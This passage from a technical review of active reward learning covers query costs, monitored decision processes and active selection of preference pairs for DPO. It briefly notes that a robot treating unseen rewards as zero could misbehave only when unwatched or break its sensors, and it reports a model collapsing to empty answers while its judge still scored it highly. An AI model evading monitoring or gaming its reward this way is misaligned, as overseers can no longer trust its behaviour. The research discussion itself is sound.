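where $E$ is the number of episodes left and $k$ sets the eagerness to ask. With 100 episodes left, a query cost of 5 and $k$ at 1, the robot asks about the left turn four times. This is a rule of thumb, since one answer would be enough if evaluators made no errors and many might be needed if they made a lot. It also ignores the cost of getting to a state that is hard to reach.

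One way to calculate the value of information is to compare the current system with the same system after it has learned one extra reward. This can miss rewards that matter only in combination, such as two steps on the same branch that must both be good for the branch to be worthwhile. Another way is to compare a system that knows every reward with one that knows every reward except the one in question.

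Krueger and colleagues compared these methods with a simpler approach that asks the same number of times everywhere. Software chose the number by simulating how well different numbers would work, and updated it before each episode. The tests ran for 4,096 episodes, with query costs of 1 and 10, on three tasks:

- a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end
- a "long-Y" of the same length, with a long unavoidable path and a fork at the end
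- a four-by-four grid with rewards that increase along the diagonal.

The value-of-information methods did better on the long-Y because they didn't ask about the unavoidable states. The simpler approach did better overall on the chain and the grid. On the chain, the value-of-information methods earned more reward, but the penalties for their questions outweighed the gain. When the penalty per question was high, never asking did remarkably well there, probably because the system started with optimistic expectations and the task was hard.

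The value-of-information methods also asked too rarely in the early episodes, when answers are most useful. To save computation, the researchers estimated performance from one randomly drawn set of possible rewards at a time. In the left-or-right example, half of the draws would give the left turn 0 points, and knowing this wouldn't improve the robot's choice. A single draw would therefore put the value of asking at zero half the time, although the average is 0.2. Krueger and colleagues describe the experiments as limited and warn against treating them as a rigorous test of the algorithms.

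### Simulating the questions in advance

Schulze and Evans try to calculate the value of asking more directly, by simulating what the system would do with the answers. Their method, BAMCP++, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also use. Before each real step, it repeats the following process many times:

1. It draws a possible version of the task, including all its rewards, according to how likely each version is given the answers so far.
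2. It simulates a series of actions in that version, with or without asking at each step. Different simulated answers lead to different later choices.
3. It adds up the rewards, subtracts the query costs and updates its estimate for the first action.

With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to the best possible plan. An earlier version, BAMCP, has the same guarantee but hardly ever asked for a reward in practice. Beyond the part of the future it had mapped out in detail, its simulated robot didn't learn from the simulated answers. Even if one action succeeded ten times out of ten, the robot was just as likely to choose the other next, so asking appeared to cost money and bring no benefit. BAMCP++ lets the simulated robot learn as it goes and averages several simulations before it rejects a question as worthless.

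Schulze and Evans tested both methods on a bandit with two actions that succeeded 20% and 80% of the time. Each question reduced the total reward by 0.5, and the methods ran 200,000 simulations. With more than 15 steps to go, BAMCP++ did about as well as a system that knew the better action but had the penalty for three questions deducted from its reward. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. Short tasks were harder for BAMCP++, because asking is then worthwhile only if the system makes almost no mistakes afterwards, and few of the simulated futures have so few mistakes.

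They then compared BAMCP++ with a version of the mind-changing cost rule and with "First-N", which asks about each action the first $N$ times it comes up. The table gives the average total reward after subtracting query costs. The highest possible reward in the fork tasks is 1 per episode.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost rule | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
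| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random tasks and the shorter fork tasks, but First-N did best on both longer fork tasks. The longer Early Fork task has only ten states, but BAMCP++ had to plan for 250 steps (50 episodes of five steps each) with no more simulations than on the shorter tasks. More episodes also give First-N longer to benefit from its early questions, even if some were unnecessary. Schulze and Evans add that First-N had an advantage because rewards were about equally variable everywhere. It would do worse if some rewards took one question to learn and others took a hundred.

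The mind-changing cost rule needed the most adjustment. The number of answers needed to change the choice is hard to estimate in these tasks, so the researchers replaced that number with a constant tuned separately for each kind of task. Without this tuning, the rule made the agent ask far too often.

### When nobody is there to ask

Active reinforcement learning assumes that a system can always see its reward if it accepts a penalty. But the reward may be unavailable because a robot's owner is at work or a sensor is broken. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) describe such situations with two connected processes. The first is the task, with its states, actions and rewards. The second is the monitor, which determines whether the robot sees the task's reward. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and its own actions,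 such as calling the owner or pressing a button. These actions can bring their own rewards or penalties.

The robot's goal is to maximise the sum of both kinds of reward:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^{\text{task}}_t + r^{\text{monitor}}_t\right)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The robot always sees the monitor reward, but instead of the task reward it may get a symbol that means "not observed". This is different from a reward of zero. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner in the room. A robot that counted unseen rewards as zero could avoid the penalty for spills by working only when nobody was watching, or by breaking the sensors.

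Optimism fails here too. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a robot in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin further away on the right. The robot can't see what a coin is worth unless it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic robot assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It learns nothing from this, so it does the same thing every time.

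Their solution is to keep exploration separate from the reward estimates. The robot counts how often it has tried each action in each state, including monitor actions such as pressing the button. If the count for the least-tried action is too low, the robot goes to that state and tries the action, regardless of the reward it expects. Otherwise it does what currently seems best. The required count grows with the logarithm of time, so it only doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, and exploration takes up less and less of the robot's time.

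The researchers tested this on several small grid tasks with five kinds of monitor:

- Rewards other than zero are hidden at random half the time.
- The robot can ask for the current reward at a cost of 0.2.
- A button turns monitoring on, and each monitored step costs 0.2.
- The robot can ask several experts at the same cost, but only one of them, chosen at random, is available at a time.
- The robot has to complete a sequence of costly actions in the right order before it can see any rewards.

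A large coin was worth 1 point and a small one 0.1. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs with every task and monitor. Hiding half the rewards at random was enough to make the other methods converge to worse policies.

However, these scores measure how well the robot did when it stopped exploring and followed its best policy, so they leave out how much monitoring it used during training. The method also observed far more rewards than its competitors and kept exploring after it had found the best policy. The experiment shows that the method can learn what it needs to, but not that it can do so with a reasonable amount of monitoring.

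### Rewards that stay hidden

Some rewards may be impossible to see, for example if there is no camera in the cellar and the owner never goes there. No amount of exploration can then guarantee finding the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the robot assume any reward it can never see is as low as it could possibly be, and choose the best policy under that assumption. In the paper's example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. If the robot can never see what is on the left, it should go up, because it is then sure to avoid the snake, even though it may miss the treasure.

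If the robot were this cautious from the start, it would also avoid rewards that it could have seen with a little effort. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have it alternate between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the robot looks for rewards it has never seen. In "optimize" episodes, it acts on what it has learned and assumes the worst about the rest. The observe episodes become rarer over time.

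To decide where to look, the robot calculates an upper limit on the chance that a reward is visible at all. After $n$ failed attempts to see it, the limit is

$$1 - e^{-b/n}$$

where $b$ sets how confident the robot has to be before it gives up. If $b$ is 3, the limit is 26% after ten failed attempts and 3% after a hundred. The robot therefore gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear.

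Kazemipour and colleagues prove a limit on how many steps the robot can spend behaving noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. The limit is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If that chance falls from 100% to 5%, the limit becomes 20 times as high. They also show for a simpler bandit problem that no algorithm can avoid this kind of delay.

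In their main test, a robot had to reach a treasure worth 1 point while avoiding a snake worth −10 and some squares whose rewards were permanently hidden. Their method learned the best cautious policy even when monitoring revealed a reward only 5% of the time, while the earlier method by Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling kept visiting the hidden squares. Telling the robot in advance how the monitor worked reduced learning time by about 30%. Across 48 smaller tests, the new method did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

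The hidden squares in the main test were worth −10, so assuming the worst was bound to work. If one of them had contained a second treasure, the cautious robot would have missed it. Part of the new method's advantage came from its starting assumptions. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method would eventually learn the cautious policy too if it started with pessimistic reward estimates.

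### Guessing the rewards nobody sees

People usually expect unfamiliar things to resemble what they already know rather than to be as bad as possible, and a reward model can predict unfamiliar rewards in the same way. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tests this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and can give up 0.2 points to see its reward. The room has more than $10^{18}$ possible states, too many to keep a separate count for each.

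With a reward model to fill in the unseen rewards, the robot soon learned to water the plants properly without asking. A version that treated unseen rewards as zero never stopped asking, because watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 points with monitoring and nothing without it. Another version, which learned only from the steps where it saw its reward, kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

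In the next test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. Those rewards did not establish whether anyone wanted the plants on the right watered. The reward model treated them like the plants on the left, and the robot watered both sides about equally well.

The same assumption failed when the researchers added cacti to the right half. The penalty for watering a cactus was 1 point, but the robot never observed this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the other plants. A cactus looked different in the robot's input, but nothing in its training had shown that the difference mattered.

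To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for new ones. Training for the most cautious policy repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved the policy according to the one that gave it the lowest score. The resulting policy watered familiar plants slightly more than the original policy did, but it watered the new kind of plant that had received the most water about a fifth as often. However, the monitored half also contained cacti, so the reward models had already learned that some plants shouldn't be watered. If they had been trained only on plants that needed water, all 500 might have predicted a reward for watering a cactus too.

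### How real evaluators differ

Krueger and colleagues assume that answers arrive immediately and that the system can ask only about what it is doing now. But people take time to respond, and keeping someone on call has its own cost. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the query cost could vary with the situation, or that a person could set it during training. Monitored decision processes allow such variation, because the cost of being watched can depend on the monitor's state.

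*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) waits until the end of each episode to ask about the actions whose outcomes were most uncertain, so evaluators don't have to answer instantly. But the most uncertain reward isn't always the most useful one to know. For example, the method might ask first about the hallway that the robot can't avoid.

A fixed query cost also has to be in the same units as the reward, so someone has to decide how many broken plates a minute of the owner's time is worth. It is easier to set a budget of, say, 500 questions. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a budget in simulated control tasks and notes that a system that asks at every step learns quickly but uses up its budget immediately. A budget avoids the conversion, but it doesn't show whether the last hundred questions were worth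 asking or whether another hundred would have been.

The theory also depends on accurate answers. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor either reveals the true reward or hides it. Krueger and colleagues allow for random variation but require the average answer to be correct and constant over time. If most evaluators prefer confident mistakes, the system will collect enough answers to settle on the wrong choice and then stop asking. If their standards rise as the robot improves, the early answers will be out of date by the time the system stops asking.

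Most of these algorithms have been tested only on problems small enough to list every state. In the 2026 version of their paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling explain that the usual guarantees require the system to visit every state repeatedly and to have some chance of seeing every reward. A language model almost never gets the same long conversation twice, so it can't count visits or ask on its first ten visits to each state. It has to judge from similar cases whether an answer would be useful. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes several methods that select training examples for language models by how uncertain the model is or how much the responses repeat each other. It also proposes a method that requests labels selectively during reinforcement learning.

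## Choosing which comparison to ask about

A system that asks for a human judgement also needs a way to choose which answers to compare. If 30 language models answer the same prompt, there are 435 possible pairs of answers, and an evaluator may have time to compare only one. The simplest method is to pick a pair at random. Active selection chooses the pair whose comparison is expected to be most informative. Researchers disagree about what kind of pair that is, and random choice has proved hard to outperform.

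### The selection loop

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a system that selects pairs for training language models. It takes 64 prompts at a time and repeats five steps:

1. Thirty language models of very different sizes answer each prompt.
2. A reward model predicts the reward for each answer and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers to each prompt.
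4. A judge decides which of the two is better.
5. The reward model trains on the new choices along with the earlier ones.

The uncertainty estimate usually comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. Where they disagree, the comparisons collected so far don't determine the answer. Christiano and colleagues trained each member of their ensemble on a different random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so each member missed about 37% of them. Melikidze and colleagues attached several small networks to one large language model and retrained only the small ones, which takes much less computation. The average of the members' predictions is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty.

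Ensemble members can appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose one member gives two answers rewards of 1 and 2, and another gives them 11 and 12. Both predict the same choice with the same confidence, yet the standard deviation of each answer's reward is 5. Melikidze and colleagues therefore pull all the rewards towards zero during training. They also keep each member close to its own random starting point, especially at first, because members that all converged on the same solution would never disagree.

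An ensemble also can't reveal a bias that most evaluators share, because every member learns it from the same comparisons.

### Why the most uncertain question can be useless

Suppose a robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: its owner wants it to tidy up quickly, or its owner wants it to tidy up quietly. It can ask the owner to compare two clips of its behaviour. If the clips are equally fast and equally noisy, both hypotheses predict a 50% chance that the owner prefers each clip. If one clip is fast and noisy and the other is slow and quiet, the speed hypothesis might predict a 90% chance that the owner prefers the fast one, and the quiet hypothesis only 10%.

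The average prediction is 50% for both questions, so a rule that picks the question with the least predictable answer would rate them equally. But the answer to the coin-toss question leaves both hypotheses as likely as before, while the answer to the other question raises one of them from 50% to 90%.

Information gain measures this difference. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, in bits, is

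$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. With two equally likely hypotheses that predict $p_1$ and $p_2$, the information gain is

$$H\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_1)+H(p_2)}{2}$$

The left-hand term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The right-hand term measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the true hypothesis were known.

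| Clips to compare | Speed hypothesis | Quiet hypothesis | Uncertainty about the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally fast and equally noisy | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Slightly faster against slightly quieter | 60% | 40% | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |
| Fast and noisy against slow and quiet | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Fast and quiet against slow and noisy | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

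The right-hand term also favours questions that people can answer. Whichever hypothesis is true, the owner clearly prefers either the fast clip or the quiet one and will express that preference 90% of the time. Someone who compares two equally good clips has to guess, and a guess provides little information. Informative questions should therefore often be easy to answer too.

That holds only when a comparison is hard because the rewards are close, which is how the Bradley–Terry model treats difficulty. Two long transcripts of an AI agent's work may differ greatly in quality and still take hours to compare. Information gain accounts for this effort only if developers divide the gain by the time each question takes, or subtract a penalty for the effort.

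### The 2017 test of ensemble selection

Christiano and colleagues sampled many pairs of clips, had each ensemble member predict which clip the evaluator would prefer, and asked the evaluator about the pairs where the predictions had the highest variance. This rule avoids the mistake of choosing a pair just because the predictions are near 50%, since two predictions of 50% have a variance of zero, while predictions of 90% and 10% have a variance of 0.16.

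Even so, when they tested their system with and without its various parts, they found that selecting queries this way worsened performance on some tasks. They called this method a crude approximation and wrote that a system should ideally choose queries by their expected value of information, which they left to future work. Later papers have sometimes described the result more favourably. For example, Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, cite the 2017 study as one where active queries did better than uniform sampling.

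Disagreement is a poor guide for several plausible reasons. Ensemble members probably disagree most about strange behaviour, such as a walking robot waving its legs after falling on its back. Comparing two such clips would give the reward model some information, but it wouldn't help the policy much if a competent robot rarely falls over. The pairs with the highest variance may also resemble each other, so if the system sends out a hundred at once, most of the answers may provide the same information. Random selection covers a wider range of behaviour and doesn't require calculating variance.

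Variance is also an imperfect substitute for information gain. Predictions of 30% and 70% have the same variance as predictions of 60% and 100%, but the information gain is 0.12 bits for the first pair and 0.24 for the second, because a surprising answer would rule out the hypothesis that predicted 100%.

### Asking about close calls

For language models, a common approach is to ask about the pair with the widest range of plausible outcomes. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and an ensemble gives four answers the following rewards.

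| Answer | Predicted reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| B | 4.8 | 4.5 to 5.1 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

A rule called InfoMax picks B and C. The gap between them could be anything from 0.5 to 3.1 points, so the chance that an evaluator prefers B could be anything from 62% to 96%. No other pair has such a wide range.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is often a waste of a question. B beats C everywhere in the range, so the reward model already knows the winner. They would ask about A and B, where the gap could be anything from −0.3 to 0.7 points and either answer might be better. Their rule picks the pair with the largest "remaining uncertainty":

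$$\text{half the width of the range} - |\text{predicted gap}|$$

For A and B this is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For B and C it is 1.3 − 1.8 = −0.5, and a negative number means the winner is settled.

The savings can be large when only a few pairs are close. Zhao and Jun consider a set of $d$ pairs in which the answer about one pair gives no information about the others. The gap is 1 point in every pair except one, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every winner right, because it gives every pair as many labels as the hardest one needs. Their rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report that their methods used labels more efficiently than existing ones on real preference datasets.

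Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair, however close. Getting the close pairs right may improve a policy very little, since it hardly matters whether a chatbot gives answer A or answer B if they are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it. They also have to assume that no two answers are exactly tied. If people were split evenly between A and B, the rule could spend the rest of its budget asking about that pair, even though neither answer is preferred.

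### A guarantee on the number of queries

Some methods have a proven limit on how many questions they will ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) proves one for a system that receives a long series of prompts, chooses two answers for each, and decides whether to request a comparison.

They describe every answer by $d$ numerical features, such as its length or how many sources it cites, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The system has to learn the weights. It calculates an uncertainty for each pair of answers, which is high when they differ in ways that earlier comparisons haven't covered well, and asks for a comparison only if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, $\Gamma$.

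Each answer reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs. With only $d$ features, there are only so many ways for a pair to be unfamiliar, so the system can't exceed the threshold more than roughly $d/\Gamma^2$ times. To tell the best answer from the next best, the threshold has to be proportional to $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best answer to any prompt and a worse one. Substituting this gives a limit of about

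$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula, so the system eventually stops asking even if prompts keep arriving forever.

With 10 features and a smallest gap of 0.5, the limit is about 400 queries. If a language model represents each answer by 4,000 numbers and the smallest gap is 0.1, the limit is 1.6 billion, which is too large to be useful for planning a budget. The smallest gap among millions of prompts could easily be much less than 0.1. Setting the system's threshold also requires knowing this gap in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, though each attempt might need more queries.

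Kong and Yang prove a similar result for evaluators who mark a robot's actions as good or bad. The robot first explores without any rewards, then asks about the most informative situations it recorded. The number of queries depends on the length of the task and the complexity of the evaluator's responses, but not on how close to perfect the policy has to be. Evaluators can make random errors as long as, for every action, they are right more often than wrong by some fixed margin. This assumption fails when most evaluators share a bias.

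### What the practical version saved

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover the method they tested on a language model. That method is a version of DPO that requests a label only if the model's predicted reward gap between the two answers is below 1.5, which means the model gives neither answer more than an 82% chance of being preferred. For the other pairs, the method trains on the model's prediction as if it were correct.

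The method used about 32,000 labels, while ordinary DPO used 62,000. It averaged 59.0 on six standard tests, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO and 57.3 for the model before either kind of training. Its advantage over ordinary DPO came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where it scored 3.6 points higher. It scored slightly lower on average on the other five tests.

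The improvement seems to have come more from the model's guesses about the easy pairs than from the selection of the hard ones. When Ji and colleagues trained only on the requested labels, without the pairs the model had labelled itself, the average fell to about 58.5, with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Ordinary DPO reached 58.6 with about 36,000 labels on pairs that hadn't been specially selected.

### Choosing pairs with a clear winner

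Melikidze and colleagues recommend asking about answers that seem far apart in quality, not close calls. In the carpet example, their rules would compare one of the best answers with D, the worst. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward, which is A and D. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each answer from its plausible range and picks the highest, then draws again and picks the lowest. It would usually compare A with D, but sometimes B with D.

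They compared these rules with several others on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset for preference training. Three of the others come from research on dueling bandits, in which a system repeatedly chooses two options and learns only which one won. InfoMax chooses the pair with the widest uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB look for the best option, so in the carpet example they would compare A with B.

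The other four methods were simpler. Random selection picks any two answers. The original UltraFeedback rule has a judge score four random answers and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen pairs the answers of a large and a small model from the same family and assumes the large model's answer is better, without asking anyone.

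The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four tests of language models trained on each dataset, and the next column gives the accuracy of reward models. The last column shows how much higher the judge scored the chosen answer than the rejected one, on a five-point scale.

| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | DPO | Reward model | Average gap in score |
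|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 | 1.0 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 | 0.9 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | 3.3 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 | 1.6 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 | 0.5 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 | 0.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 | 0.2 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 | 2.8 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 | 2.6 |

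All three dueling bandit rules produced worse data for DPO than random selection did. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB were good at finding excellent answers but paired them with each other, leaving little contrast to learn from. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat models trained on 60,000 randomly selected pairs, which is the basis for the claim of using one-sixth of the data.

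The evidence for choosing comparisons is weaker for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset. InfoMax did about as well as random selection. When Melikidze and colleagues ran their own two rules five times each, the reward model improved by an average of 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, almost the same as with random selection in the table. The two rules kept their advantage in DPO over these repeats, at 0.114 and 0.101.

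### Why contrast helps DPO

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) offers a mathematical reason why DPO benefits from contrast between answers. If two answers are equally good, evaluators will choose each about half the time, and these choices push the policy in opposite directions. The paper defines a prompt's preference variance as how much the predicted chance that one answer beats the other varies across pairs of the model's own answers. For "Are you an AI assistant?", the answers are nearly identical, so every prediction is close to 50% and the variance is close to zero. For "How to hack a computer?", some answers may refuse and others comply, so the variance is high.

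The size of the DPO update for a prompt is provably at most proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. If the variance falls to an eighth, the limit on the update falls by half. This explains why a model learns little from some prompts, but it doesn't prove that the model learns something useful from prompts with high variance, since a large update can also go in the wrong direction.

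Choosing pairs with a large gap makes it less clear why an evaluator is needed. In the carpet example, the reward model already gives A a 97% to 99% chance of beating D, so the evaluator's judgment provides less than 0.2 bits of information, even if the pair is excellent training material. DeltaQwen, which used no labels, produced the best DPO result in the table. Much of the benefit must therefore come from which two answers the policy sees together, and much less from the evaluator's judgment of them.

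Labels still matter where the reward model or a simple rule might be wrong. DeltaQwen was by far the worst method for training reward models, and it lost much of the advantage it had with DPO when two alternatives were used instead. A larger model's answer also isn't reliably better on every subject.

### An experiment where random selection held up

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy keeps generating new answers and learning from judgements of them. The selection rule first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest reward gap according to the policy itself. The paper compared this rule with random selection of the same number of pairs, using four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

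They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The table gives these win rates, averaged over three runs. It shows results from two of the stronger judges on the harmlessness task, which uses prompts from HH-RLHF, and results on UltraFeedback prompts with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Task and judge | Language model | Random selection | Active selection |
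|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| Following instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

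Active selection never had a clear lead in these tests, and it was sometimes well behind. It was also much slower, taking 181 seconds for one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

A high win rate didn't always mean a better model. In one run, Gemma-2B gradually stopped writing and gave empty answers to all 16 test prompts, yet the reward model used as its judge rated it above the starting model more than 70% of the time. So Oh and colleagues also tracked scores on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the harmlessness task with two of the weaker judges, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average score on these tests by 10 to 12 percentage points, while active selection hardly changed it. Most of the drop seems to come from individual runs that collapsed.

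Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models, but their other results don't show this consistently. When Llama-3.2-3B learned to follow instructions using judgments from DeBERTa, the weakest judge, the model's average score fell by 9 points with active selection and rose by 1 with random selection.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Like Oh and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues preferred pairs with a large predicted gap, so we can't conclude that one group used the right rule and the other the wrong one. The two methods differ more in where the answers come from. Melikidze and colleagues chose from the answers of 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, so there was nearly always a very good answer and a very bad one. Oh and colleagues chose from several answers by the same policy, which are likely to be more alike.

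One of Melikidze and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. DRTS produced substantially worse results when they used only the 15 largest models, but with the five largest and the five smallest it did about as well as with all 30. Selection seems to need a varied set of answers, and a single policy may not provide one.

The two experiments also predict the gap differently. Melikidze and colleagues use a separate ensemble, which may predict preferences that the policy has not yet learned. Oh and colleagues use the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities, so a gap of 4 points means that the policy already strongly favours one answer. If the judge agrees, DPO multiplies the update by 0.02, because there is little left to correct. If the judge disagrees, the factor is 0.98, but this should be rare if the policy is good. The rule used by Oh and colleagues may therefore use many of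 its labels on preferences that the policy has already learned.

The random-selection baseline also differs between the two cases. A random pair from 30 models often contains two answers that the policy would never have written. In online DPO, both answers are always recent ones from the policy, so the judgement corrects something the policy does. Oh and colleagues think this makes even random pairs good training material.

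Their rule for choosing prompts may have caused problems of its own. It measures uncertainty by how improbable the policy's answers are, and a long answer is nearly always less probable than a short one. Unless the software corrects for length, the rule will favour prompts that tend to get long answers. They tested only this one kind of active selection and no model with more than 7 billion parameters, so another rule might still do better.

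### Labels saved and human effort saved

AI judges supplied the labels in both experiments, so neither measured human effort. Melikidze and colleagues had a large language model score each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it followed instructions, then counted the answer with the higher average as the winner. In a separate check, this judge agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time. They write that they didn't intend to fully replace human judgement, and they suggest adding an interface for human evaluators in future.

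Other results that seem to rely on human labels may rely on a model's labels instead. Guo and colleagues report that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance produced a better model than training on the whole dataset. They call the labels the original human annotations, but Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as a synthetic dataset whose answers were scored by a judge model. Ji and colleagues also describe their labels as human, but they used the dataset used to train Zephyr, which Melikidze and colleagues list among the models trained on synthetic preferences.

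The results could be better or worse with human evaluators. People should find it quick and easy to choose between the best and worst of 30 answers, so a rule that selects pairs with large gaps might reduce their time even more than it reduces the number of labels. Rules that select close calls might reduce their time by less, since people may take longer over each comparison and make more mistakes.

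The extra computing time matters less when people supply the labels. If a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, the additional 172 seconds per cycle in Oh and colleagues' experiment would cost 14 cents, which is trivial next to the $100 an expert might charge for a comparison that takes an hour. The delay would matter more if the expert had to wait for the next question, because 172 seconds of their time costs nearly $5.

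To test whether active selection saves human effort, researchers could give two groups of evaluators the same number of hours, show selected pairs to one group and random pairs to the other, and train a policy on each set of judgements. A third group, who hadn't seen any of the training pairs, could then compare the two policies.

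## Feedback that is easier to give

A well-chosen question can still waste an evaluator's time if the answer takes too long to give or leaves out most of what they noticed. Someone who has read two long chatbot answers could just pick the better one, but they could also say how much better it was or what was wrong with the other.

The table compares six formats. The fourth column gives the maximum information, in bits, that one answer could provide if every possible answer were equally likely and the evaluator made no errors.

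| Format | What the evaluator does | Time | Most one answer can tell | How it becomes reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Views one output and presses a button | One viewing | 1 bit | As a score, or as a label for a reward model to predict |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Views one output and picks a number | One viewing | 3.5 bits | The same way, after allowing for how each person uses the scale |
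| Comparison | Views two outputs and picks one | Two viewings | 1 bit | Through the Bradley–Terry model |
| Ranking of four | Views four outputs and sorts them | Four viewings and some sorting | 4.6 bits | As comparisons or as a series of choices |
| Written remark | Views one output and writes about it | One viewing and the writing | No fixed limit | A person or a model turns it into a score or a corrected output |
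| Facial expression | Watches | No extra time | Depends on the software | Software guesses which button the person would press |

### Information per minute

A format that makes each answer easier may also require many more answers, so a fairer way to judge formats is by how much the reward model learns per minute of the evaluator's time.

Suppose a chatbot answer takes a minute to read, and deciding which of two answers is better takes 10 seconds. Comparing two answers then takes 2 minutes 10 seconds and provides at most 1 bit of information, or 0.46 bits per minute. Ranking four answers takes four minutes of reading and at most five decisions, or 4 minutes 50 seconds in total. There are 24 possible orders, so the ranking provides up to 4.6 bits, or 0.95 bits per minute. Ranking provides about twice as much information per minute because the evaluator reads each answer once and uses it in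 several decisions.

A ranking of A, B, C and D contains six comparisons, but they provide less information than six separate ones. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the other three results follow. Six independent choices could turn out in 64 ways, and 40 of those contain a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking. The six comparisons also share errors. An evaluator who misreads A and puts it last instead of first reverses three of them.

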